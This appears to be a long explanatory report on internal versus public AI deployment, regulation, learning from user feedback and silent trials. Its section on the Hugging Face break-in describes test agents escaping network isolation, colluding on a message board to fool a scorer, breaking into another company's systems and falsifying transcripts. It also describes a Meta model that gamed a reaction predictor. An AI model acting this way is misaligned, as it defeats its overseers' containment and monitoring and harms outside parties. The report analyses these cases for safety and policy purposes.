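The experiments show a blocklist getting longer, which is much simpler than a neural network learning from examples. The distinction makes little difference to someone whose message never arrives, although deleting an entry from a list is easier than removing what a network has learned. The tests ran from November 2019 to January 2020, so they can't show whether the practice continues. Citizen Lab asked Tencent what allowed it to use outside users' files this way and got no answer.

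WeChat's filter harmed people by working as its owner intended, unlike the classifiers discussed earlier, whose harm came from mistakes. Checking the filter's error rates would therefore not reveal the problem. An outsider would have to ask what the filter is for and whose messages feed it.

### Code and advice that staff adopt

When a model assists staff, an employee stands between its text and the public. This is a real safeguard, but it weakens as the amount of text grows. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Outsiders may never read such code, but they use the products that depend on it.

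Suppose the forum's programmers make 1,000 changes to its software each month, and one in 200 contains a security flaw. Reviewers catch 80% of these five flaws, so one reaches the forum. An assistant then lets the programmers make 5,000 changes a month with the same rate of flaws. The reviewers have less time for each change and catch only 60%. Ten of the 25 flaws now reach the forum each month, and any of them could expose members' private messages.

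Staff may also work with a less restricted model than the public gets. Kwon and Casper note that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Employees can sometimes change a model's standing instructions or connect it to other systems. Someone with these permissions could use the model to cause harm deliberately, or cause harm by accident with a badly written prompt.

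Internal models also help to build their successors. Amodei has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". If an internal model makes a mistake in the code that selects training data, the effects may appear in a public product a year later, when no one remembers their source. ChatGPT's goblins are a harmless example of how a quirk can persist from one model to the next. Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal use as upstream of public use. On this view, testing released models protects the public from an internal model only if the tests can find whatever the internal model passed on.

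### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent can affect outsiders even if no one acts on its advice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these controls and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of this activity.

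OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

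Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

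Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. KQED reports that the company shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets on its site, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

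OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to its own training, which had rewarded them for completing tasks and had reinforced some of their cheating, so the incident isn't evidence about trolls or about learning from user data. It shows only that keeping a model unreleased doesn't physically confine it. A model that can run code on a computer connected to other computers may be able to reach them, even if it hasn't been released. An abuse detector that only returns one number per comment can't do this.

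Keeping the model internal may even have made the attack more likely, because OpenAI left out of these tests protections that it had given its public products. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on the original tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

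The company ran these tests itself, in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of what the team had seen.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also isolated its test systems more strictly and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

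The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described cases similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat. It also reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Should the strongest models stay internal?

Some people who work on these models now want to keep the strongest ones from the public permanently. In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

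The case for internal use is strongest where the danger comes from users. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to plan a serious attack. A service with 500 million users would have about 500 such people. A company with 5,000 employees would have a 0.5% chance of employing one, if its employees were no more likely than the public to plan an attack. The company also knows its employees' names and can log what they do. But a malicious employee may have a helpful-only model and access to the company's servers, so each bad user could do much more harm.

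The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Mills's sources said the strongest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Reserving them for internal use would leave them where staff were already struggling to control them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

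Anthropic is right about this, and the attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for it. But the employees who favour internal use also have a point, because a model that is hard to control would probably be no easier to control with millions of users, some of whom would try to make it misbehave. So internal use can be safer than release and still be unsafe. If a model is too dangerous even for its developer to run, the company has to stop running it, not just restrict who can use it.

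### Fewer witnesses and a private advantage

Many people outside a company examine its public products. OpenAI's tests before release failed to stop the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but the company recognised the problem within days of the release. Kwon and Casper list users' reports, outside research, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny among the signals that a released model produces whether or not its developer wants them. An internal model produces almost none of these signals. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators have inspectors on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before a drug goes on sale.

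The July attack became public partly because its victim published an account before OpenAI had identified its own role. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's systems, outsiders might have learned of it much later or not at all.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company and received more than 1,000 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that none of the removed material was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says it took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There was so much material that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

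METR also acknowledges that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, but inspectors who depend on invitations have a reason to soften their criticism, and companies can avoid inspection by inviting no one.

Internal use can also concentrate power. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. A company could use such a model to plan its strategy, study its users' behaviour or speed up its research, while competitors and critics work with weaker tools. Kwon and Casper think these advantages are too valuable for companies to give up. If so, a developer that promises not to release a model may sacrifice less than it seems to.

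Defenders can suffer from unequal access as well. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers. The obstacle here was a filter on public models, but a victim would face a similar disadvantage if the best models were available only inside the companies that built them. Mills mentions a partial remedy that some people favour, which is to give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science.

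### What the law covers before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described governance of the internal use of highly advanced AI as apparently absent. It found that most of the legal definitions of "deploy" it examined were broad enough to include internal use. Several governments have since passed or proposed more specific rules. These target the largest general-purpose models, so they would not normally cover a forum's abuse detector.

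California's law, SB 53, passed in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report on each new model begins only at release. But the law has separate rules for internal use. They apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must:

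- publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- explain in it how it reviews those risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally";
- send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". The state also gets summaries instead of the underlying test results and can't independently check them. The company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. A model assessed in January could be trained daily and given access to new tools throughout February, and each change might look too small to report.

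SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, including one that involves an internal model. Most categories in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face.

The part of the definition that covers deception could still apply. It requires that a model deceive its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, that this materially increase catastrophic risk, and that it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. It is odd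 that a developer's duty to report can be in doubt after its AI agent breaks into another company.

Officials can still question a company about a model it keeps internal. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states demanded transparency from the company. The notice says that OpenAI "released" the model, although OpenAI says the main model was for internal use only. Under SB 53, the duties that apply depend on whether a model was released or only used internally.

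By October 2026, New York and Illinois had followed California in enacting laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's rules on internal use are nearly identical to California's, but Kwon and Casper note that New York requires developers to register with the state and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act probably covers more internal use than its focus on products suggests. It applies when a company puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use". In January 2026, Kwon and Casper analyzed two research exemptions. The first covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. They read this exemption narrowly and think a model used to speed up commercial AI development wouldn't qualify. The second covers research, testing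 and development before a system goes on the market or into service. An evaluation like OpenAI's might qualify if the company wasn't yet using the model for other work, but the boundaries were untested when they wrote.

A code of practice under the Act adds duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose the greatest risks. Those that sign it agree to manage these risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

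The United States had no comparable federal law as of 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a company could avoid this requirement by keeping the model internal. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view.

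## When does learning require people to see what the model writes?

A company that doesn't show the public its model's outputs doesn't learn how the public would react to them. How much this matters depends on why the company wants people to read the outputs. It may be offering a conversation as its product, it may need feedback on the model's own outputs, or it may want to find failures that appear only in real use.

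If the product is a conversation, customers have to see what the model writes. A forum's chatbot for newcomers is useless if newcomers never see its answers, even if paid testers like them. This is a reason to release the chatbot, but the owner doesn't have to train it on what happens after the release.

Feedback and failures are less clear-cut, because paid testers, staff and other models can supply some of both.

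### What a log of old conversations leaves out

Suppose the forum's owner already runs a chatbot and wants to know whether people would like a new one better, without showing the new one to anyone. The owner has a log of old conversations with users' reactions, but users reacted only to the replies they saw.

Statisticians partly correct for this by reweighting the log. Let x be a user's message, a the reply the old chatbot gave, and r the reaction, with 1 for a like and 0 for anything else. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old chatbot would give that reply to that message, and π(a|x) the probability that the new one would. The estimated share of the new chatbot's replies that users would like is the average, over the whole log, of

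r × π(a|x)/μ(a|x).

A reply that the new chatbot would give twice as often therefore counts double.

Say the log holds 1,000 replies to similar messages. Of these, 990 were type A, a short answer, and users liked 60% of them. Ten were type B, an answer with an example, and users liked 80%. The old chatbot never gave type C, which asks the user a question first. The new chatbot would split its replies evenly between A and B.

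| Reply | Times shown | Likes | μ | π | Weight, π/μ | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 594 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 300 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 400 |
| C | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | None | None |

The weighted likes add up to 700, so the estimate is 70%. More than half of that total comes from eight likes. With only ten replies of type B, the standard error of the 80% figure is about 13 points, so B may be no better than A.

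The formula's estimate is even noisier than that, because the number of type B replies in the log also varies by chance. Suppose the old chatbot happened to give 15, with 12 likes. The estimate for a new chatbot that always wrote type B would be 120%, which is impossible. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of replies fixes this and gives 80%.

Nothing fixes the problem with type C, because the log contains no information about it. If a new chatbot wrote C half the time and A the other half, the formula would give 30%, as if users had disliked every C. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 60%, as if they had liked C as much as A.

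Real text is much harder to reweight than three types of reply, because a chatbot seldom writes the same reply twice. If the new model gives each word of a 100-word reply 1.1 times the probability that the old model did, the reply's weight is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, and one user's reaction to that reply could decide the whole estimate.

The owner also needs to have recorded μ. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) trained models on public logs of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The logs didn't include the probabilities those models had given to their words, so the researchers had to use a biased approximation.

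### Fresh outputs without a public

On-policy feedback is feedback on the outputs of the model being trained. It needs no reweighting, because π and μ are the same and every weight is 1. Someone or something has to assess each new output, but the assessor doesn't have to be a member of the public.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much fresh outputs help. The researchers started with collections of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled. In offline training, the model learned directly from those pairs. In online training, the researchers first trained a judge model on the same pairs, then had it compare new answers as the model being trained wrote them. A larger model, with 11 billion parameters, supplied the labels in place of human raters.

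Online training reached a higher peak on all four collections, which is a little surprising because both methods used the same labels. To test whether online training did better because it covers a wider range of answers, Tang and colleagues saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them, and trained another model on them offline. This barely helped on three of the four collections. Offline training improved when the answers were close to what the model would have written at the start of training.

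Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a large gap in a more capable model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They varied how often the training software updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's on a set of general requests, and the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems.

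| Training | Writing copy updated | Win rate on general requests | Accuracy on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline | Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online | Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online | Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

For the general requests, the training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that members of the public had with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the new answers to these prompts, and software checked the maths answers against known solutions. No user read any of the answers during training, and answers that were ten steps out of date worked almost as well as fresh ones. The win rates are based on another model's judgments, though, and were lower when a second model, GPT-4o, was the judge (38.3% for offline and 60.1% for online training).

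A model doesn't always learn most from its own outputs. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from comparisons of its own answers and 3.1 from an existing collection. Zephyr, which started with a much lower score, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the collection. After a round of training on the collection, Zephyr gained far more from its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples first and good ones later. A developer with a weak model may therefore lose nothing at first by using other people's data.

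Fresh outputs don't solve the problem of type C either. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that this kind of training depends on what the model generates, so it can't do much for good behaviour the model rarely produces. If the forum's chatbot never asks a clarifying question, neither the public nor a judge can reward it for asking one, but a member of staff can write some examples of such questions.

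A judge also becomes less reliable as training goes on. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the judge's accuracy fell as the model's answers became less like those the judge had trained on, and the answers eventually got worse. A developer who relies on a judge therefore needs new human labels from time to time, but paid raters can provide them.

### What paid testers can do that users won't

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to talk with Meta's chatbots, including BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which can search the internet. After each reply, the workers said whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they explained why in their own words and picked out what had gone wrong. They could then suggest a better search, mark the useful part of the search results, or write a better reply.

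The researchers trained new versions on different parts of this feedback and had crowdworkers talk with those too. The figures are the share of replies that the workers considered good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments in the workers' own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad ratings | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by the workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
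| Corrections to the step that went wrong | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Ratings and corrections together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Detailed corrections helped both chatbots more than ratings did, and combining corrections with ratings helped most. The workers had seen replies from these chatbots, so their feedback was close to on-policy, and collecting it required no public release.

The feedback also seems to have helped a model that the workers had not been rating. Meta used the corrections, along with other dialogue data, to train a 175-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, more than 50 times as large as the chatbots that had produced most of the replies. Workers rated 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for a model of the same size that was given only a few examples in its prompt. The other dialogue data probably explains some of the difference.

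Xu and colleagues warn that paid workers differ from people who choose to use a chatbot. Asking real users for detailed corrections might drive them away. Users may not even press a button to give feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a "Love" reaction.

At Meta's scale, that was still enough to train on. These users had seen the assistant's own replies, so this is the clearest case here of learning from the public by talking to it. Meta used predictions of these reactions as one of three reward signals. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave the most weight to these predictions got 28% more Love reactions than one that ignored them, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. With too much of this training, a model learned to end its replies with lines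 such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

After training the predictor, Meta had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted reactions for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when real users tried the versions. So a company could use reactions it already has to screen new versions in private. However, Meta hadn't trained those ten versions to score well on the predictor, and the "Sending Love" replies suggest that its predictions are less trustworthy for a model trained to do so.

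### Learning from someone else's conversations

A company with no public chatbot can still train on logs of conversations with other companies' chatbots. Researchers often do this because few public logs exist for newer models. The users in those logs were reacting to replies the model in training didn't write, and the gains have been smaller or harder to attribute to the users.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested whether users' complaints in such logs can improve a model. The users in WildChat had seen replies from 2023 versions of GPT. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new replies and trained Vicuna, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate them. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench contains longer and more complicated requests.

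| Replies that Vicuna imitated | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to a random selection of messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to messages where the user had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but written in light of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best score on the short questions but the worst on the long ones. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely. A simpler method, which encouraged replies users praised and discouraged those they complained about, barely changed the MT-Bench score and lowered the WildBench score to 24.3.

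Jin, Xu and colleagues got better results from the same source in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They kept the users' messages from WildChat, discarded ChatGPT's replies, and had Llama 3.1 write new ones. Where a user had asked for changes, Llama revised its reply, and the researchers trained it to prefer the revision. The users had been responding to ChatGPT's replies, so some of their requests presumably didn't fit Llama's.

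A judge model preferred Llama's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before Llama was trained on the revisions and 52.0% afterward. When Llama wrote the revisions without seeing the user's feedback, training on them still raised the rate to 46.3%. So about 14 of the 20 points came from practice on real requests, and about 6 from what users said about the replies. Without a reward model to filter out bad examples, most of the gain disappeared.

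Conversations from 1,268 people also produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten people. This favours learning from the public over a small team of testers, but the public had already provided these conversations by talking to ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues also raised Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8% using simulated users, who said only which step of a solution was wrong.

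The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs neither a judge nor new replies. It uses the fact that a model often knows what it should have written once it has read the user's next message:

1. The software takes a message, the chatbot's reply and the user's follow-up from the log.
2. The model computes the probability of each word in the reply, first without the follow-up and then with it.
3. For each word, the software computes log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it).
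4. Training makes words with a positive result more likely and words with a negative result less likely.

Suppose someone asks for a one-word answer, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the second word from 0.5 to 0.05, the log ratio for that word is about −2.3, and the model learns to stop after the first word. If the next message is about something else, it barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

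The users in these logs had seen replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of the gains for other models were modest. After training on 14,000 conversations, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on the general requests that Lanchantin and colleagues also used. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but became slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. Training the smaller model to imitate the logged replies instead cut its score to 18.9%.

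Kleine Buening and colleagues also had the model learn from reactions to its own replies. The model quickly adapted to each user's taste, but the users were simulated. They warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to corrupt the model, so a company that used it with real users would still have to deal with trolls.

None of these three experiments compares reactions to a model's own replies with reactions to another model's while keeping everything else the same. There is some indirect evidence that it matters which model wrote the replies. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that extracts general lessons from a model's experience in use, and reports that it is critical that the lessons come from the same model that learns from them.

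### Satisfied users and wrong answers

Even feedback on a model's own outputs can mislead if the people giving it can't tell whether the model succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts judged successful. The experiments varied who or what judged the attempts, and all the users were simulated.

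In an imaginary online shop, a model with 0.6 billion parameters started at a score of 13 out of 100. When it learned only from attempts that had actually succeeded, it reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When it learned from its own judgments of its work, it improved for about a week and then declined. In a year-long test where it also received the user's comments, its average score ended at 5.

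Kongsilp then added a separate model to read the users' reactions. In three of five runs, it classified shoppers' polite thanks as approval when they had given up. The shopping model trained on those failures on the first night, and its score fell to nearly zero and never recovered. A stricter version learned only from clear verdicts. Four of its five runs stayed fairly close to the best possible result for two weeks, but their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of the stricter version's lessons were wrong, but it found only about two a day, and Kongsilp hasn't established whether that caused the decline.

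In a second test, the model worked in customer service. Unlike the shoppers, who knew what they had bought, these customers couldn't see whether the model had made the right changes in the company's database, and they often thanked it sincerely when it hadn't. The separate model classified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. It still fell to 13% when the model learned only from real successes, so misplaced thanks were just part of the problem.

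These models were very small, and what they learned in the shop was mostly just how to complete a purchase. But the point about thanks doesn't depend on model size. A newcomer to the forum who asks how to wire a socket may thank the chatbot for a dangerous answer. An electrician on the staff would catch the danger, though the newcomer is the better judge of whether the answer was clear.

For tasks with a checkable result, the best feedback may come from checking the result rather than from readers. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from a single bit after each task, which records whether the database ended up in the correct state. An automatic check or a human reviewer could supply that bit without any reaction from the public.

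### Failures that appear only in real use

Real users are hardest to replace when a company doesn't know what it is looking for, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o's flattery became obvious only after release. One reason is that testers have far fewer conversations than users do. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a team of fifty testers, each having 40 conversations, has an 18% chance of encountering it at least once. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily, although somebody would still have to notice them.

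A company can get some of those numbers in private by running a new model on messages that people have already sent to an old one, then having staff or a judge review the answers. This works well for the first message of a conversation, but later messages depend on what the chatbot said. Jin and colleagues found that in 83% of messages after the fifth turn, WildChat users were retrying a request and giving feedback on earlier replies. Those messages make little sense after a different reply. Simulated users can continue the conversation, but only in ways that their designers or the underlying model can produce.

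Paid testers write real follow-ups and can deliberately try things ordinary users rarely do. They are less useful for finding faults that depend on the user's own situation. A tester can pretend to be lonely or to be planning a risky investment, but won't come to rely on the chatbot for months or act on its advice. To learn how doing so affects people, researchers need real users, but not the whole public. Volunteers who know about the study may be enough.

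These failures matter less for a confined model because most of them occur in conversation. A company can keep its model confined without knowing how the model would treat a lonely user, but it needs to find out before lifting the restriction. It can't learn this from a long record of good work as a classifier or ranker.

### Tasks that need no exposure

Spam and abuse detection don't require anyone to read text by the model, because the labels are attached to the messages. Once a moderator has marked a comment as abusive, the owner knows that "abusive" is right and "harmless" is wrong, whichever the detector chose. These tasks have no equivalent of type C, so the owner can test a new detector on old comments without weights or estimates of μ. By contrast, a user's reaction to one chatbot reply reveals very little about the other replies the chatbot could have written.

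Tang and colleagues also tested their trained models as classifiers, having them pick the better of two answers from the fixed collections. Models trained offline were right 60 to 70% of the time, while those trained online were right less than half the time, even though they wrote better answers. So a fixed log can be useful for training a classifier even if it is poor for training a model to write.

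An abuse detector needs fresh labels because slang changes and abusers adapt. Those labels come from new comments that people write to each other. But a detector that deletes comments automatically can stop some of these labels from being collected. If members never see the deleted comments, nobody reports the mistakes, and the log again contains reactions only to what people saw. Someone has to see the detector's decisions to fix this, but the owner can have staff moderators check a random sample of deletions.

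Search ranking is closer to conversation, since people click only on results they see, and more often on those near the top. A ranker that never shows a page learns nothing about it. But the possible results are a limited set of existing pages, so the owner can show some of them at random. Suppose a search has 20 suitable results, and on 5% of 100,000 visits the software picks one at random for the top position. Each result then gets about 250 random appearances at the top. If 20% of people click on it, the standard error of its measured click rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The owner also knows μ exactly, so the reweighting formula works as intended. Users occasionally see an odd result, but no text written by the model.

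## What arrangements lie between silence and open conversation?

A developer has several options between hiding everything a model writes and letting anyone chat with it. Staff can approve the model's replies in advance, run it where nobody sees the answers, or wait before releasing what it has learned. They can also steer a public model with a hidden one, block some topics, or admit only some users. Each arrangement lowers different risks, and a developer can combine several.

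### Choosing from approved replies

Google's Smart Reply suggests three short answers to an email, and the user can send one with a tap. The network behind it could write its own replies, but Google didn't use it that way. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain in *Smart Reply* that the network had learned from real emails, so its most likely reply could be "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". Removing swear words from its vocabulary would not have prevented either reply.

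Google instead used the network to score replies from a fixed list, which it built in three steps:

1. Software replaced names, phone numbers and similar details in users' emails with placeholders, then collected the most frequent sentences. This gave a few million.
2. Engineers defined about 100 intents, such as "thanks", with three to five examples of each. Software spread these labels to similar sentences and found further intents.
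3. Human raters checked whether the leading sentences for each intent belonged there.

When an email arrives, a small network first estimates how likely the user is to answer it from a phone. Only about 11% of messages pass this stage. The larger network then searches for the most probable replies one word at a time, dropping any opening that doesn't begin a reply on the list. Finally, software picks the top three replies that have different intents. Because the network is strongly biased towards agreement, the software replaces the third suggestion with a refusal if the three include an acceptance but no refusal.

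People used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from the mobile version of Inbox, Google's email app at the time. Each day it produced about 12,900 different suggestions covering 376 intents. When the engineers turned off the step that varies the intents, clicks fell by about 7.5%. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version with the same stages and a new way to select from the list.

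The list also protected privacy, because a sentence had to occur in many users' emails to get onto it. Lee Luda's developer had no such rule for its store of replies. The raters who approved the sentences judged only whether each one fitted its intent, not whether it could offend. "Ha ha" fits the intent "funny" but would be a terrible answer to news of a death. Google relied on the first network to hold back suggestions for sensitive emails, and on users to reject bad suggestions.

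The main drawback is that the system can only say what someone has already said. A forum's chatbot could answer "How do I change my password?" this way, but not a question about one member's unusual boiler. Checking the replies is practical, though, since someone who reads 200 an hour could get through 13,000 in 65 hours.

Approved replies can still influence people. Google's engineers decided that users should always have a way to say no. If they hadn't, more users would presumably have said yes.

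### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about live cases, and software stores them for researchers to compare later with what happened. Hospitals test medical AI this way. Nobody sees or acts on the predictions during the trial, so they can't come true by changing a patient's treatment.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys are obstructed, meaning that the child will eventually need surgery. An AUC of 0.50 in the table is no better than guessing.

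| Test | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial after repairs | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, so it was useless. Kwong and colleagues suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the training images were JPEGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model fixed most of the problem.

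The 0.85 is slightly inflated, because the researchers found the repair by experimenting on the same images. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and tested it on new ones, and the result of 0.91 is better evidence. If the hospital had skipped the first silent trial, doctors would have seen the model predict surgery for every child.

Silent trials take time because someone has to wait for the outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025 that met its criteria. Nearly all reported accuracy and similar measures, but far fewer discussed how people would use the tool.

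### What silence can't measure

A study in Nairobi shows how much a silent trial can miss. Penda Health, a network of clinics, built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw these alerts with colleagues for whom the tool ran silently.

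At first the alerts made hardly any difference. In both groups, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, which only clinicians in one group could see. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts often arrived too late, a fault that had not shown up in testing. They made the software faster, coached the clinicians, and told each one how their record compared with their colleagues'. Unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% of visits in the group that saw them and stayed at 40% in the other.

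A purely silent trial would have counted the alerts correctly but shown none of this. It would also have missed an effect on the clinicians' habits. Among those who saw alerts, the share of visits whose first check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes.

Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with visible alerts. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

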